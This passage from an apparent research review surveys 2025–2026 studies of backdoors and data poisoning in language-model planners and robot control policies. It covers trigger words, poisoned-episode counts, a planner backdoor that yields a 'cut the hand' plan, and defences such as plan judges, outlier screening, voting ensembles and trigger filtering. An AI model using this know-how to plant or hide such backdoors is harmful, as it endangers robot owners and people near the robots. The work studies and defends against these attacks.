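Results are similarly mixed for language models that use software tools. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that later fine-tuning could erase a backdoor, weaken it, leave it in place or redirect it. A robot developer who fine-tunes a downloaded checkpoint may therefore remove a backdoor by chance, but cannot rely on this. Checking whether the backdoor remains is also difficult, because the test requires the trigger.

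### When the plan is corrupted

Some robots use a language model to write a plan, such as finding an apple, picking it up and putting it on a cutting board, and separate software to carry out each step. Al Nahian and colleagues attacked the planning part. In their setup, a general language model runs on a central server, and each robot adapts it with a soft prompt, a small set of trained numbers sent with every request. The backdoor is in the soft prompt, so someone who inspected only the central model would not find it.

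The paper assumes that the attacker either supplies the data for training the soft prompt or does the training. The attacker also has access to the language model's weights during training but cannot change them. The results therefore apply more to a well-placed supplier than to a stranger who contributes a few bad plans. The amount of poisoned data was also large. Most experiments used two trigger words and, for each, added poisoned copies of 10% of the clean examples.

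In tests of seven language models on household tasks, 97% to 100% of the harmful steps appeared in the plan when the instruction contained a trigger word. Without a trigger word, more than 99% of plans had no harmful steps. In a household simulator, the attacked models' plans for six ordinary tasks worked 44% to 71% of the time on average, about as often as the unattacked models' plans (37% to 69%).

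Success on some individual tasks changed much more than those averages. Llama-2's success rate at working on a computer fell from 96.9% to 61.5% after the attack, while its success rate at watching television rose from 4.7% to 50.8%. A customer might have noticed these changes by comparing the model with an unattacked version, but customers rarely have one.

Poorly chosen trigger words can also expose a backdoor, because unrelated words may activate it too. When Al Nahian and colleagues planted ten triggers using words from earlier studies and random additions, unrelated words set off the harmful plan in up to 71.6% of tests. The figure was 2.5% with triggers they had selected by calculation.

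They demonstrated the attack once on a real robot arm on a wheeled base, with toy fruit, a toy knife and a toy hand. The instruction was to serve an apple, with the made-up word "herical" added at the end. The resulting plan was to put the apple on the cutting board, pick up the knife and cut the hand. Patel (2026), in *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn*, gives the trigger as "CF", so there may have been more than one version of the demonstration. Neither account gives a success rate for the physical robot.

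BadVLA's trigger makes the arm's movements deteriorate until the task fails. If an attack corrupts the robot's plan instead, the software that moves the arm still works normally, so the robot may carry out the harmful steps competently. The attacker can use any skill the robot has, and the damage may come several steps after the trigger.

A plan is a short list of words, so a person or another program can read it and spot a step such as "cut hand" before the robot moves. A VLA instead outputs a stream of numbers for the gripper's position, rotation and opening. With BackdoorVLA, the robot can therefore competently do the wrong task without ever producing a readable plan.

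### What PROTEA caught and missed

*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that relies on plans being readable. A second language model checks the robot's plan and can stop the robot. Checking each action alone is not enough, because a harmful plan may consist of individually harmless steps. For example, a robot might pour bleach into a cup, move the cup to a table and, after several unrelated actions, serve coffee in it. PROTEA therefore discards objects that the plan doesn't involve, goes through the plan one step at a time and records what has happened to the remaining objects.

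The team tested it on household plans to which they had added harmful behaviour. They wrote 91 such behaviours by hand, covering fire, electrical hazards, property damage, harm to animals, poisoning and the loss of important items. In the harder cases, they scattered the harmful steps among harmless ones.

They compared PROTEA with simply showing the judge the whole plan. Recall is the share of harmful plans that the judge caught, and precision is the share of its alarms that were correct:

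| Judge | Whole plan: precision | Whole plan: recall | PROTEA: precision | PROTEA: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 94.0% | 80.7% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 85.5% | 75.4% | 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 95.5% | 68.9% | 94.6% |

For these three models, the step-by-step method caught no more harmful plans than the simple one but raised many more false alarms. The judges flagged a robot for approaching a bin, turning on a second light or throwing away clean towels. Altaweel and colleagues think assessing one action at a time made the judges overpredict harm.

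PROTEA did help three other models. When shown the whole plan at once, Llama 3.3 caught 78.7% of the harmful plans, Mixtral 53.2% and Phi-4 50.7%. They did worst when the harmful steps were far apart. Checking the plans step by step raised their recall substantially, even in the hardest cases. Every model still had the most trouble catching the loss of important items, such as keys or a phone thrown in the bin, probably because throwing something away is a normal household task and the harm depends on the item.

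False alarms would be a bigger problem in a home than the table suggests. If half of the test plans were harmful, Grok-3-mini with PROTEA stopped about 43% of the harmless ones, and GPT-4o-mini, shown the whole plan, stopped about 10%. Almost every plan in a real kitchen is harmless, so nearly all of the alarms would be false, and the owner might soon switch the judge off.

Altaweel and colleagues did not test PROTEA on plans from a planner with MuTRAP's backdoor. Their six categories of harm don't include directly injuring a person, as MuTRAP's best-known plan does. A judge would probably flag "cut hand", but a careful attacker would choose something less obvious. PROTEA also needs a correct description of the room and a judge that nobody has tampered with. Adnan Siraj Rakin, who worked on both projects, told Patel that many robotics companies don't train their own language models and may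 use models trained by third parties. A company that buys its planner from a supplier may well buy its judge from one too.

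## Poisoned episodes on real robots, 2026

Most of the VLA backdoor tests described so far ran in simulation. The attackers usually controlled more than the data, whereas a volunteer who uploads a few recordings to a public site controls only those. In 2026 three groups planted backdoors in policies that ran on physical robot arms, using ten or fewer poisoned episodes per task.

### One word and a Lego brick

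Bühler and Schutera tested how few poisoned episodes could disable a robot. After fine-tuning SmolVLA on their 320 clean Lego episodes, they trained three copies of the model for another 40,000 steps, one on the clean episodes alone, one with a single poisoned episode added and one with three. In a poisoned episode, the word "!Imperio" comes before the usual instruction, the camera image never changes and every action is the same joint position. A policy that learns to associate the word with that position moves the arm there and leaves it there.

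Each model then made 120 attempts to put the brick on the black square within 30 seconds. The instruction was normal in 30 attempts and contained the trigger word at the beginning, middle or end in the other 90.

| Poisoned episodes added to 320 clean ones | Success without the word | Success with the word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | about 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | about 50% | 0% |

With three poisoned episodes, the robot failed all 90 attempts. The word's position made no difference, although the word had always come first in training.

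When the word was present, the unpoisoned model's success rate already fell to 27.8% (25 of 90 trials), possibly because it coped badly with unfamiliar wording. The single poisoned episode therefore lowered success from 27.8% to 6.7% (6 of 90), not from 50%. Luck in the trials is unlikely to explain a gap that size, but luck in training could, because there was only one model for each dose and two training runs on the same data can turn out differently.

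The robot did not learn the attacker's movement from the single episode either. Bühler and Schutera compared each policy's predicted joint angles with 80 held-out recordings, on a scale where 1 is the closest match. After one poisoned episode, the score was 0.94 both with and without the word, so the arm still moved in roughly the right way but missed. After three, the score fell to 0.17 when the word was present. The single episode may have begun to create a backdoor, or it may have made the policy more sensitive to any strange word. Bühler and Schutera tested only one nonsense word, and a second would have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

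The evidence that normal behaviour survived is also fairly weak. Fifteen successes in 30 trials are compatible with a true success rate from about one third to two thirds, so a moderate decline would have gone unnoticed.

### The starting position as a trigger

*State Backdoor*, from January 2026, uses the position of the arm's joints at the start of a task as the trigger, which a person is less likely to notice than an odd word in an instruction. The attacker can alter the fine-tuning data but does not know which model the victim uses and cannot otherwise influence its training. Somebody must also put the arm into the chosen position to set off the backdoor. The paper suggests a maintenance technician, who adjusts the joints as part of the job.

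The experiments used an SO-101 arm, as in the Lego experiment. It performed five tasks, including opening a drawer, pressing a button and inserting a peg. Each task had 100 recorded episodes, and the team poisoned ten of them by pairing the chosen starting position with reversed actions. They trained five policies: SmolVLA, π0, OpenVLA and two smaller ones, ACT and Diffusion Policy. The team used a stand-in model to search for suitable starting positions, and positions found with one model worked about as well on others.

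In 100 trials per task, the attacked policies failed 89.5% to 98.3% of the time from the trigger position. From the normal position, their success rate was at most 3.7 percentage points below that of unattacked policies. 100 trials cannot produce a figure such as 98.3%, so the team must have averaged over further runs that it did not describe in the paper.

"Attack success" again means any failure of the task, and the paper does not report how often an unattacked policy fails from the trigger position. In the Lego experiment, an unfamiliar word alone reduced the unpoisoned model's successes by nearly half, and an unfamiliar starting posture might also cause failures without any poisoning. The team looked for trigger positions close to the normal one, which should make this effect smaller, but its size is unknown without a test of the unattacked policy.

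The attack was less effective in the LIBERO simulator. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and task group, the failure rate with the trigger was between 81.5% and 90.1%, about the same as for the team's comparison attacks, which used visible triggers. In one of the other two combinations, ACT on the long tasks, the attacked policy succeeded 48.3% of the time without the trigger, so it failed 51.7% of the time. With the trigger, its reported failure rate was 45.7%. Taken at face value, the trigger made the robot slightly more reliable, and the figures for Diffusion Policy have the same problem. The physical results are much stronger, but another group should repeat them with the missing control.

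### Making a robot finish somebody else's task

Both of these attacks only had to stop the robot from doing its job. In November 2026, Huang, Chen and colleagues tried to make a robot do a different job by poisoning 1% of the data (*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*). Whenever a particular object was in view, the robot was meant to pick it up and put it in a place the attacker had chosen, whatever the instruction. In the main simulated test, five of the 500 demonstrations showed this behaviour.

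Their attacker has far more control than a volunteer. The attacker has the policy's weights, uses them to tune the appearance and placement of the trigger object, and carries out the fine-tuning. The training procedure also limits how much the clean examples overwrite what the policy learns from the poisoned ones.

For comparison, Huang and colleagues adapted BackdoorVLA, which mixes poisoned demonstrations into ordinary fine-tuning, and used the same 1% poisoning rate. Each figure below is an average over four groups of LIBERO tasks, with 500 triggered runs per group. OpenVLA-OFT is a version of OpenVLA that predicts several actions at once.

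| Model | Attacker's task completed, Huang and colleagues | Attacker's task completed, BackdoorVLA | Instructed task failed, BackdoorVLA | Instructed task failed, unattacked model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 75.3% | 10.6% | 93.7% | 32.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 79.0% | 16.8% | 70.3% | 5.8% |
| π0 | 78.3% | 17.9% | 74.8% | 8.7% |
| π0.5 | 80.3% | 16.6% | 72.3% | 5.9% |

Five poisoned demonstrations in an ordinary training mixture usually made the robot fail its own task, but seldom made it complete the attacker's. The robot nearly always moved towards the trigger object and went wrong later. In one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT often picked up the object and released it, but the share of runs that left it stably in the right place was 45 percentage points lower than the share that released it.

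Li and colleagues had reported a much better result for BackdoorVLA on OpenVLA, 61% with 2% of the data poisoned. The lower poisoning rate may not explain the difference, because the two teams used different triggers, target tasks and training settings. Huang and colleagues also had little reason to optimise a competing method.

Within this attack, the same five demonstrations produced very different results. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT completed the attacker's task in 86.4% of runs with the full method, 20.4% when the trigger object was left untuned, and 68.8% when the object was tuned but clean and poisoned examples shared a single set of updates. The poisoning rate alone is therefore a poor predictor of how well an attack will work.

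The physical test used a six-jointed AgileX arm running π0.5. Huang and colleagues trained one policy for four tasks, such as putting a toy apple in a bowl, with 200 clean and two poisoned demonstrations per task. The trigger was a blue cup, which the robot was meant to put on a white plate.

The robot did what the attacker wanted in 46 of 80 triggered trials and failed its instructed task in 72. Some of those failures would have happened without the cup, because the backdoored policy completed only 48 of 80 tasks when the cup was absent. A policy trained on clean data completed 50. The 46 are harder to attribute to ordinary error, since a robot told to move an apple would be unlikely to put a cup on a plate by mistake. On the hardest task, which had two steps, the robot did what its owner wanted in 6 of 20 trials without the cup and what the attacker wanted in 14 of 20 with it, probably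 because the attacker's task was easier.

### Why a few examples can be enough

Clean episodes normally don't contain the trigger, so none of them contradicts what it predicts. A small linear model makes this more precise. Let $t_i$ be 1 if training example $i$ contains the trigger and 0 if it does not, and let $v$ be the weight that the model gives to the trigger. Suppose that $m$ of the $n$ examples are poisoned, that $e_i$ is the model's prediction error on example $i$, and that the loss $L$ is half the mean squared error. Then

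$$
\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i t_i = \frac{m}{n}\,\bar e ,
$$

where $\bar e$ is the average error on the poisoned examples. The clean examples have $t_i = 0$ and drop out of the sum. Adding more of them makes each step on $v$ smaller, but none of them pulls $v$ back.

An attacker can poison a dataset without falsifying any actions. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025), the trigger appears only in examples where the recorded action, pressing the accelerator, was already correct. Poisoning 5% of those examples, or 2.31% of the whole dataset, raised the attacker's control over the policy from chance to nearly 100%. The policy had learned a deliberately planted shortcut, much like the accidental ones in pooled laboratory data.

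This explanation does not prove that a handful of episodes will be enough to backdoor a VLA. In the linear model the trigger has its own weight, but a neural network uses many of the same parameters for the trigger and for everything else. Huang and colleagues found that when clean and poisoned examples updated the same parameters, the two kinds of update conflicted in 68% of comparisons. Clean examples can therefore weaken a backdoor even if they don't contain the trigger.

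The argument also depends on the trigger being absent from the clean data. That is a safe assumption for "!Imperio" but not for a cup, because many clean demonstrations may contain a cup that the robot leaves alone. The argument explains why a policy loses nothing by learning the backdoor, but not how many poisoned episodes are needed to teach it.

In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026), Seddik and Seddik work out some of the missing quantities for a very simple model, a single artificial neuron that sorts inputs into two classes. They calculate how strong a trigger must be to work when a share $r$ of one class is poisoned. As $r$ shrinks, the required strength grows in proportion to $r^{-1/2}$ if the neuron cannot adapt the features it uses, but only to $r^{-1/4}$ if it can, as modern networks do. Accuracy on clean inputs barely changes in either case.

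If the number of clean episodes rose from 320 to 22,900 while the number of poisoned ones stayed at three, the poisoned share would fall by a factor of about 72. By these formulas, the trigger would then have to be 8.5 times as strong without feature learning, but only 2.9 times as strong with it. Small image-recognition networks also needed weaker triggers when they could learn features. However, the formulas assume unlimited data, so they include the poisoned share but not the number of poisoned examples. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) presents a related theory in which a larger poisoned share can strengthen a model's response to a weak trigger and weaken its response to a strong one. Neither theory covers a robot carrying out a long series of actions.

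### A fixed number or a fixed share?

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that, for the language models they tested, an attacker needed about the same number of poisoned samples however large the dataset was. Researchers have usually described poisoning by its rate. If an attacker needed to poison a fixed share of the data, a bigger dataset would be safer, because the attacker would have to contribute more.

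Researchers pretrained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training text.

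Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned a single 8-billion-parameter model with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples, and the number of poisoned examples still mattered far more than their share. Because the model's size was fixed, this result can't be due to larger models making up for the dilution by learning more from each example.

The linear model suggests why. The effect of each training step on $v$ is proportional to the share $m/n$, and the number of steps in one pass through the data is proportional to $n$. The factors of $n$ cancel, so the total effect of one pass depends only on $m$. This matches the fine-tuning experiment, which used one pass through the data.

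Robot developers often train on the same episodes many times. Bühler and Schutera trained for 40,000 steps and *State Backdoor* for 200,000, each on a few hundred episodes. If a developer keeps the number of steps the same but uses a dataset 72 times as large, the policy trains on each poisoned episode about one seventy-second as often. The poisoned share of the dataset would then matter even if the backdoor depends on how many times the policy trains on poisoned episodes. This is an inference from a linear model, and none of the three robot studies tested it.

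The number of poisoned examples needed also varies, and can be well above 250. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) trained a tool-using language model to take an extra, harmful action once the date reached a certain year, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 training runs. The model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data, but backdoors became common from about 1,000. As in the gibberish experiment, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share, but the number needed was several times higher. This was a less demanding test of dilution, because the clean data varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples.

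Near the threshold, Pallakonda and colleagues trained four models on the same numbers of examples with different random seeds, and the backdoor's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%. The smolVLA experiment had only one model per dose, so the difference between one and three poisoned Lego episodes could be partly due to the seed.

Other language-model experiments have found both lower and higher thresholds than these. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a small model responded to the trigger occasionally with 15 poisoned examples and over 90% of the time with 23. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) tested triggers that required several pieces of text to appear together. With nine pieces, 10,000 examples were too few in some runs, and with ten they were too few in most.

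Keeping the poisoned share of the data constant does not give a predictable result either. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), some of whom also worked on the 250-document result, poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text for models of three sizes. They then trained the models on clean data to operate a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the models run an attacker's command, and the team counted a success if at least one of 32 attempts at a prompt produced that command.

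When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model and 92.7% for the largest, which had 4 billion parameters. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the rates were 2.1% and 10.5%. All the models trained on the same amount of text, so neither the number nor the share of poisoned documents explains the differences.

The poisoned 0.1% contained about 240 times as much text as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. This suggests that a backdoor needs more poison if the behaviour is complicated and has to survive later training. Still, the largest model sometimes ran the command when the poisoned share was only 0.0005%, which is close to the amount of text in the 250 documents.

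A VLA has more in common with a vision-language model than with a text-only model. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that backdoors in one vision-language model worked with 1% of the data poisoned and failed completely with 0.1%. But in the same dataset, a tenfold cut in the poisoning rate also cuts the number of poisoned examples tenfold, so the result doesn't show which of the two matters. The robot studies have the same limitation. Bühler and Schutera never changed the number of clean episodes, so their result can equally well mean "three episodes" or "about 1%".

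### What this means for 22,900 volunteer episodes

The choice between those readings makes a large difference for a collection like the LeRobot community data, which has about 22,900 episodes. If the number matters, three poisoned episodes would be enough, or 0.013% of the collection. If the share matters, the same proportion as three to 320 gives

$$
22{,}900 \times \frac{3}{320} \approx 215 .
$$

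Bühler and Schutera estimate about 230 episodes because they round the rate to 1%. Datasets in the collection average 48 episodes, so three poisoned episodes would fit easily into one volunteer's upload, while 215 would fill four or five typical uploads.

Nobody has tested either prediction at that scale. The true number could lie between the two, or neither might be enough for the attack to work. Bühler and Schutera added their poison in the last stage of training, so no later clean training could weaken it, whereas poison in the community data would enter during pretraining, before users fine-tune the model.

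To test whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned episodes or on their share of the dataset, an experiment would have to vary the numbers of clean and poisoned episodes separately. A laboratory could combine each of 320, 2,700 and 22,900 clean episodes with 3, 25 or 215 poisoned ones, making nine mixtures. If the number matters, three poisoned episodes should work equally well at all three dataset sizes. If the share matters, 3 in 320, 25 in 2,700 and 215 in 22,900 should give the same result, and 3 in 22,900 should have little effect.

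Each mixture would need several training runs because results vary with the random seed. The laboratory should also run the comparison both with equal passes through the data and with equal training steps, and retest the policies after fine-tuning them on clean data. For comparison, it would need to test unpoisoned policies with the trigger and with other unfamiliar words.

With nine mixtures, four training runs for each and 120 trials per policy, as in the Lego experiment, one training schedule would require 4,320 trials. These would take at most 36 hours of robot movement, which is manageable for a laboratory. Training the policies would probably cost more than running the trials. The laboratory would also have to run the experiment separately for an attack that stops the robot and one that makes it complete another task, since the results at 1% suggest that the second attack needs many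 more examples or a much more capable attacker.

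## Detecting and removing poisoned training data, 2025 to 2026

A developer who wants to train on 22,900 volunteer episodes has several chances to stop an attack. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, sorts defences by when they act. Before training, the developer can screen the episodes. During training, the developer can limit how much any one source affects the policy. After training, the robot's owner can test or repair the policy, or monitor it while the robot works. Hershkovitz doubts that any one defence is reliable, because well-made poisoned data looks valid and repair methods are still immature and costly.

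The VLA experiments described below all tested defences on policies that had already been trained, so the discussion here of screening and training relies more on reasoning than on measurements from robots.

### Screening episodes before training

A common way to screen data is to look for outliers. The developer describes each episode by a list of numbers $z$, such as how far the joints travelled and how much the image changed. From a set of trusted episodes, the developer computes the average $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. Every new episode then gets a score,

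$$
s = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu),
$$

and the developer sets aside any episode whose score is above a threshold. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Betrays*, use the same score on small pieces of the camera image while the robot is working, but the arithmetic is the same for whole episodes.

Suppose each episode is described by two numbers, joint travel and image change, with a correlation of 0.8. If they are normally distributed, a threshold of 7.8 passes 98% of clean episodes. An episode 1.5 standard deviations above average on both scores 2.5 and passes. An episode 1.5 above average on travel and 1.5 below on image change scores 22.5 and fails, because the arm supposedly moved a lot while the picture barely changed.

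A robot episode records the same event as video, joint readings, commands and an instruction, and these have to agree. Text offers fewer such checks, because a false sentence may have nothing in the file to contradict it. Software that has the arm's dimensions and the camera's position can calculate where the gripper should appear in each frame. It can also check whether the motors could have produced the recorded movement in the time available. A vision-language model can describe the video, and the developer can compare that description with the instruction. Checking the gripper's position would be fairly easy with DROID, which includes camera calibrations, but much harder with a volunteer dataset that has an unmeasured camera called "laptop".

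The developer can also replay the recorded commands in a simulator and see whether the arm follows the recorded path and completes the task. This works best for movement through empty space. Once the robot touches something, the simulation needs the object's position, weight and friction, and placing a simulated cup a centimetre off could make a grasp from an unpoisoned recording miss.

How much these checks would reveal depends on how the attacker made the poison. The right-hand column is an inference from the attacks' designs, not a test result:

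| Poisoned episodes | What could give them away |
|---|---|
| One still image and one fixed joint position (Bühler and Schutera) | Fifteen seconds of identical frames, which a real camera almost never produces |
| Reversed actions (*State Backdoor*) | The arm in the video moves against the commands, if the attacker kept the original video |
| Another task's actions (BackdoorVLA) | The actions don't fit the instruction, and may not fit the video either |
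| Correct actions, with the trigger added only where the driver accelerates (*Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*) | Nothing within a single episode |

BackdoorVLA takes its target actions from other demonstrations in the same benchmark, so the movement looks normal by itself. If an attacker physically performs the wrong task with the trigger in view, the video, joint readings and dynamics will all be consistent with each other, and only the instruction will not match them.

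Some bad episodes pass nearly every physical check. *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics* (2026) adds 80 mirror-image episodes to 206 clean ones in a simulated task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block. A mirrored push obeys the same physics, and the mirrored block has the right shape because the T is symmetrical. To detect these episodes, a developer would have to check where the block ended up.

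The case in the last row of the table has no false records, so the developer would have to notice that an object appears with one action far more often than chance would explain. Developers would look for an accidental shortcut in the same way. Real datasets contain so many objects and actions that plenty of harmless pairs will also coincide.

### What a 2% false-alarm rate costs

Suppose a collection has 23,000 episodes, of which 23 are poisoned, and a detector catches 90% of the poisoned ones and wrongly flags 2% of the clean ones. The expected number of flagged episodes is

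$$
0.90 \times 23 + 0.02 \times 22{,}977 \approx 21 + 460 \approx 480 .
$$

Only about one in 23 of the 480 flagged episodes is poisoned. If each episode lasts 15 seconds, a person could watch all the flagged ones in two hours, compared with 96 hours for the whole collection. But the poison may not be obvious at normal speed, and checking each flagged episode carefully for five minutes would take 40 hours. Flagging 2% of a collection the size of Xiaomi's would leave about 2,000 hours of video to review.

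On average, two or three poisoned episodes would remain. If the detector misses each one independently, there is about a 41% chance that at least three get through. Three were enough to disable the robot in the Lego experiment, though with far fewer clean episodes. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because episodes from one attack tend to resemble each other, so a detector may catch nearly all of them or nearly none. Once a reviewer has confirmed one poisoned episode, they can search for similar ones and for others from the same contributor.

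Deleting all 480 flagged episodes without review to prevent a backdoor could make the robot less reliable in ordinary use, even though they are only 2% of the data. Outlier screening flags whatever is unusual, including recoveries from mistakes, odd kitchens and rare camera angles, and such episodes stop a policy from learning shortcuts.

### Limiting the influence of any one source

If screening misses some poisoned data, the developer can still train in a way that limits its effect. One method is to divide the episodes into, say, 100 groups, using a fixed rule that assigns each episode independently of the others, and train a separate policy on each group. When the robot has to make a choice, such as which object to pick up, it takes the option that most of the 100 policies select.

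A poisoned episode that an attacker adds can affect only the policy trained on its group. If the winning choice has $N_1$ votes and the next has $N_2$, each corrupted policy can reduce the gap by at most two, by moving its vote from one to the other. The choice therefore stays the same as long as the number of poisoned episodes $m$ satisfies

$$
2m < N_1 - N_2 .
$$

If the vote is 80 to 20, adding 29 episodes cannot change the result, whatever they contain. This is a certified defence, meaning it guarantees the policy's behaviour up to a stated number of poisoned examples. The guarantee would cover the 23 in the screening example, even if nobody found them.

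The developer can also keep each contributor's uploads together in one group. The same vote then protects against up to 29 malicious contributors, however many episodes each uploads. This is useful because one volunteer can easily upload 50 episodes. However, it requires reliable records of who contributed what, and an attacker with 30 accounts would defeat it.

None of the VLA defences described below offers a guarantee like this, and one would be hard to get. Training and running 100 VLAs is expensive, and each would learn from only 1% of the data. Developers also usually start from a shared checkpoint. If that checkpoint contains a backdoor, all 100 policies inherit it and the guarantee no longer holds.

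Robot actions are also mostly continuous, so there are often no discrete choices to vote on. The developer could instead take the median of the policies' outputs. With 101 policies, 23 corrupted ones can move the median by at most 23 places in the ranking, so the action must stay between the 28th and 74th of the original values. That range may be narrow when the policies agree, but if half would pass a cup on the left and half on the right, the median could send the arm into the cup. Small errors within this range can also accumulate over a long task, as they do in behaviour cloning generally.

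Some published proofs give weaker guarantees than certification. In *TrustVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on how far a repaired action can stray from the clean one, but the proof assumes that their system has already detected and located the trigger. They state that the defence is not certified.

### Repairing a finished policy

A company that downloads a checkpoint usually can't screen the data used to train it. The cheapest repair is to fine-tune the checkpoint on trusted episodes, but the linear model in the previous section suggests that this may do little to weaken a backdoor if those episodes never contain its trigger.

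Huang and colleagues tried this on their own attack in simulation. The share of triggered runs in which OpenVLA-OFT completed the attacker's task fell from 86.4% to 77.4% after 1,000 steps and to 73.4% after 5,000. Clean performance also fell slightly, so they suspect that part of the drop occurred because the robot had become less capable overall.

The results were no better on industrial hardware. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, poisoned five episodes, a tenth of their data, so that a robot would drop the part it was lifting when a common workshop object was in view. They tested two tasks on two arms, a FANUC and an xArm, and the attack worked in at least 8 of 10 trials in every case. They then fine-tuned the screw-sorting policy on three different amounts of clean data. At each amount, the attack still worked in three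 or four of five trials, and the robot never completed its proper task with the trigger present. Five trials per condition is very few, but these results give no reason to rely on clean fine-tuning. The attack by Zhou and colleagues, which was designed to survive clean fine-tuning, also largely did so.

A more targeted repair begins by searching for the trigger. The defender adds the same small patch to a set of clean images, then repeatedly adjusts it to make it smaller while changing the policy's output as much as possible. If a very small patch changes the output in the same way on many images, it may be the trigger or something similar. The defender then trains the policy to give the correct actions when the patch is present.

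A weakness of this approach in VLAs is that a search could find a powerful patch even in a model with no backdoor. Li and colleagues, who developed BackdoorVLA, tested specially calculated patches and image changes on OpenVLA models that had no backdoor. Three of these methods made the robot fail in 94% to 100% of simulated runs.

*When Attention Betrays* tested two trigger-search defences, UNICORN and BTI-DBF(P), on backdoored OpenVLA models running on real robots. Averaged over four tasks, the robot took the attacker's unsafe action in 93.3% of triggered trials without a defence, 75.0% with UNICORN and 61.7% with BTI-DBF(P). These partial repairs also lowered clean performance, from 82.5% to 72.5% with UNICORN and 75.0% with BTI-DBF(P).

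Repairing a backdoored policy works much better when the owner knows the trigger. *TMT* (2026) describes a method that runs the same task in two copies of a scene, one with the trigger and one without. A frozen copy of the backdoored policy chooses actions from the clean scene, and a second copy learns to produce those actions in both, so the method doesn't need a clean model. In simulation, success with the trigger present rose from almost zero to between 92.2% and 95.5% for three different attacks, and clean performance fell by at most 2.2 percentage points. But the owner needs scenes containing the trigger, so they probably can't use the method until somebody has found the trigger or it has caused an accident.

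An owner who can identify the poisoned episodes could delete them and retrain the policy from scratch. Researchers are also looking for ways to remove the episodes' influence directly from the trained policy, which would take less compute. *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics* compares such methods with policies trained only on the clean episodes. This is the right comparison because a policy can also lose a backdoor by getting worse at everything.

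### Filtering what the robot sees

The owner can also leave the policy unchanged and try to remove the trigger from its inputs, but simple filters have mostly failed. For BackdoorVLA and the attack by Huang and colleagues, attack success in the table means completing the attacker's task. For BadVLA and the attack by Zhou and colleagues, it means the share of normal successes lost. All results are from simulation, on OpenVLA or OpenVLA-OFT.

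| Defence | Attack | Attack success, before → after | Clean performance, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added to images | BackdoorVLA | 75.4% → 75.6% | Not given |
| Random changes to the instruction | BackdoorVLA | 75.4% → 75.6% | Not given |
| Language model that looks for triggers in the instruction | BackdoorVLA | 75.4% → 54.7% | Not given |
| Protective text before the instruction | BackdoorVLA | 75.4% → 0% | Fell to 0% |
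| Mild JPEG compression | Huang and colleagues | 86.4% → 75.2% | 95.2% → 90.2–94.6% |
| Slight blur | Huang and colleagues | 86.4% → 72.6% | 95.2% → 90.2–94.6% |
| Strong JPEG compression | BadVLA | 100% → 100% | 97.1% → 96.0% |
| TrustVLA | BadVLA | 100% → 7.0% | 97.1% → 97.0% |
| TrustVLA | Zhou and colleagues | 100% → 2.2% | 96.0% → 95.7% |

After protective text told the robot to perform only normal tasks, it did not perform any of them. The language model did surprisingly badly even though the trigger in the text was conspicuous, the word "magic" between asterisks. Noise and compression fail when the trigger is an object, such as a popcorn box, because the object remains recognizable in a slightly blurred image.

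TrustVLA detects triggers by monitoring uncertainty inside the network. It first uses clean runs to measure how this uncertainty normally varies across the image and from layer to layer. In the backdoored models, a trigger made the uncertainty abnormally even. When that happens, the system covers small regions of the image one at a time until covering one returns the uncertainty pattern to normal. It then paints over that region to match the surroundings and gives the repaired image to the policy.

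TrustVLA raised no false alarms in 2,000 clean runs for either attack, but it needs enough clean examples for calibration. In a separate test on saved samples, it wrongly flagged about 17% of clean ones after calibration on five examples and 2.5% after calibration on 40. On a real robot arm with BadVLA's backdoor, the trigger cut successes at moving strawberries to a bowl from 17 of 30 runs to 1, and TrustVLA brought them back to 15. On a block-stacking task, the trigger cut successes from 28 to 1, and TrustVLA brought them back to 24.

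*When Attention Betrays* presents Bera, a method that also finds and reconstructs suspicious image regions. On the four physical tasks with OpenVLA, it cut attack success from 93.3% to 5.0%, while clean performance fell from 82.5% to 80.0%. The attack was rather conspicuous, since the main trigger was a checkerboard that covered a tenth of the view and the poisoning rate was 30%. A red bottle cap trigger, which fitted the scene better, was harder to remove.

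Zhang and colleagues built a filter that erases suspicious areas in the background, on the assumption that the trigger lies away from the objects the robot is handling. With the filter, the robot completed its task in all five triggered trials, but they also report one successful attack in five. These results are hard to reconcile unless they come from different runs. On a small computer of the kind a factory might install, the filter reduced output from 32 to 29 cycles in ten minutes.

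### Detectors on attacks they were not built for

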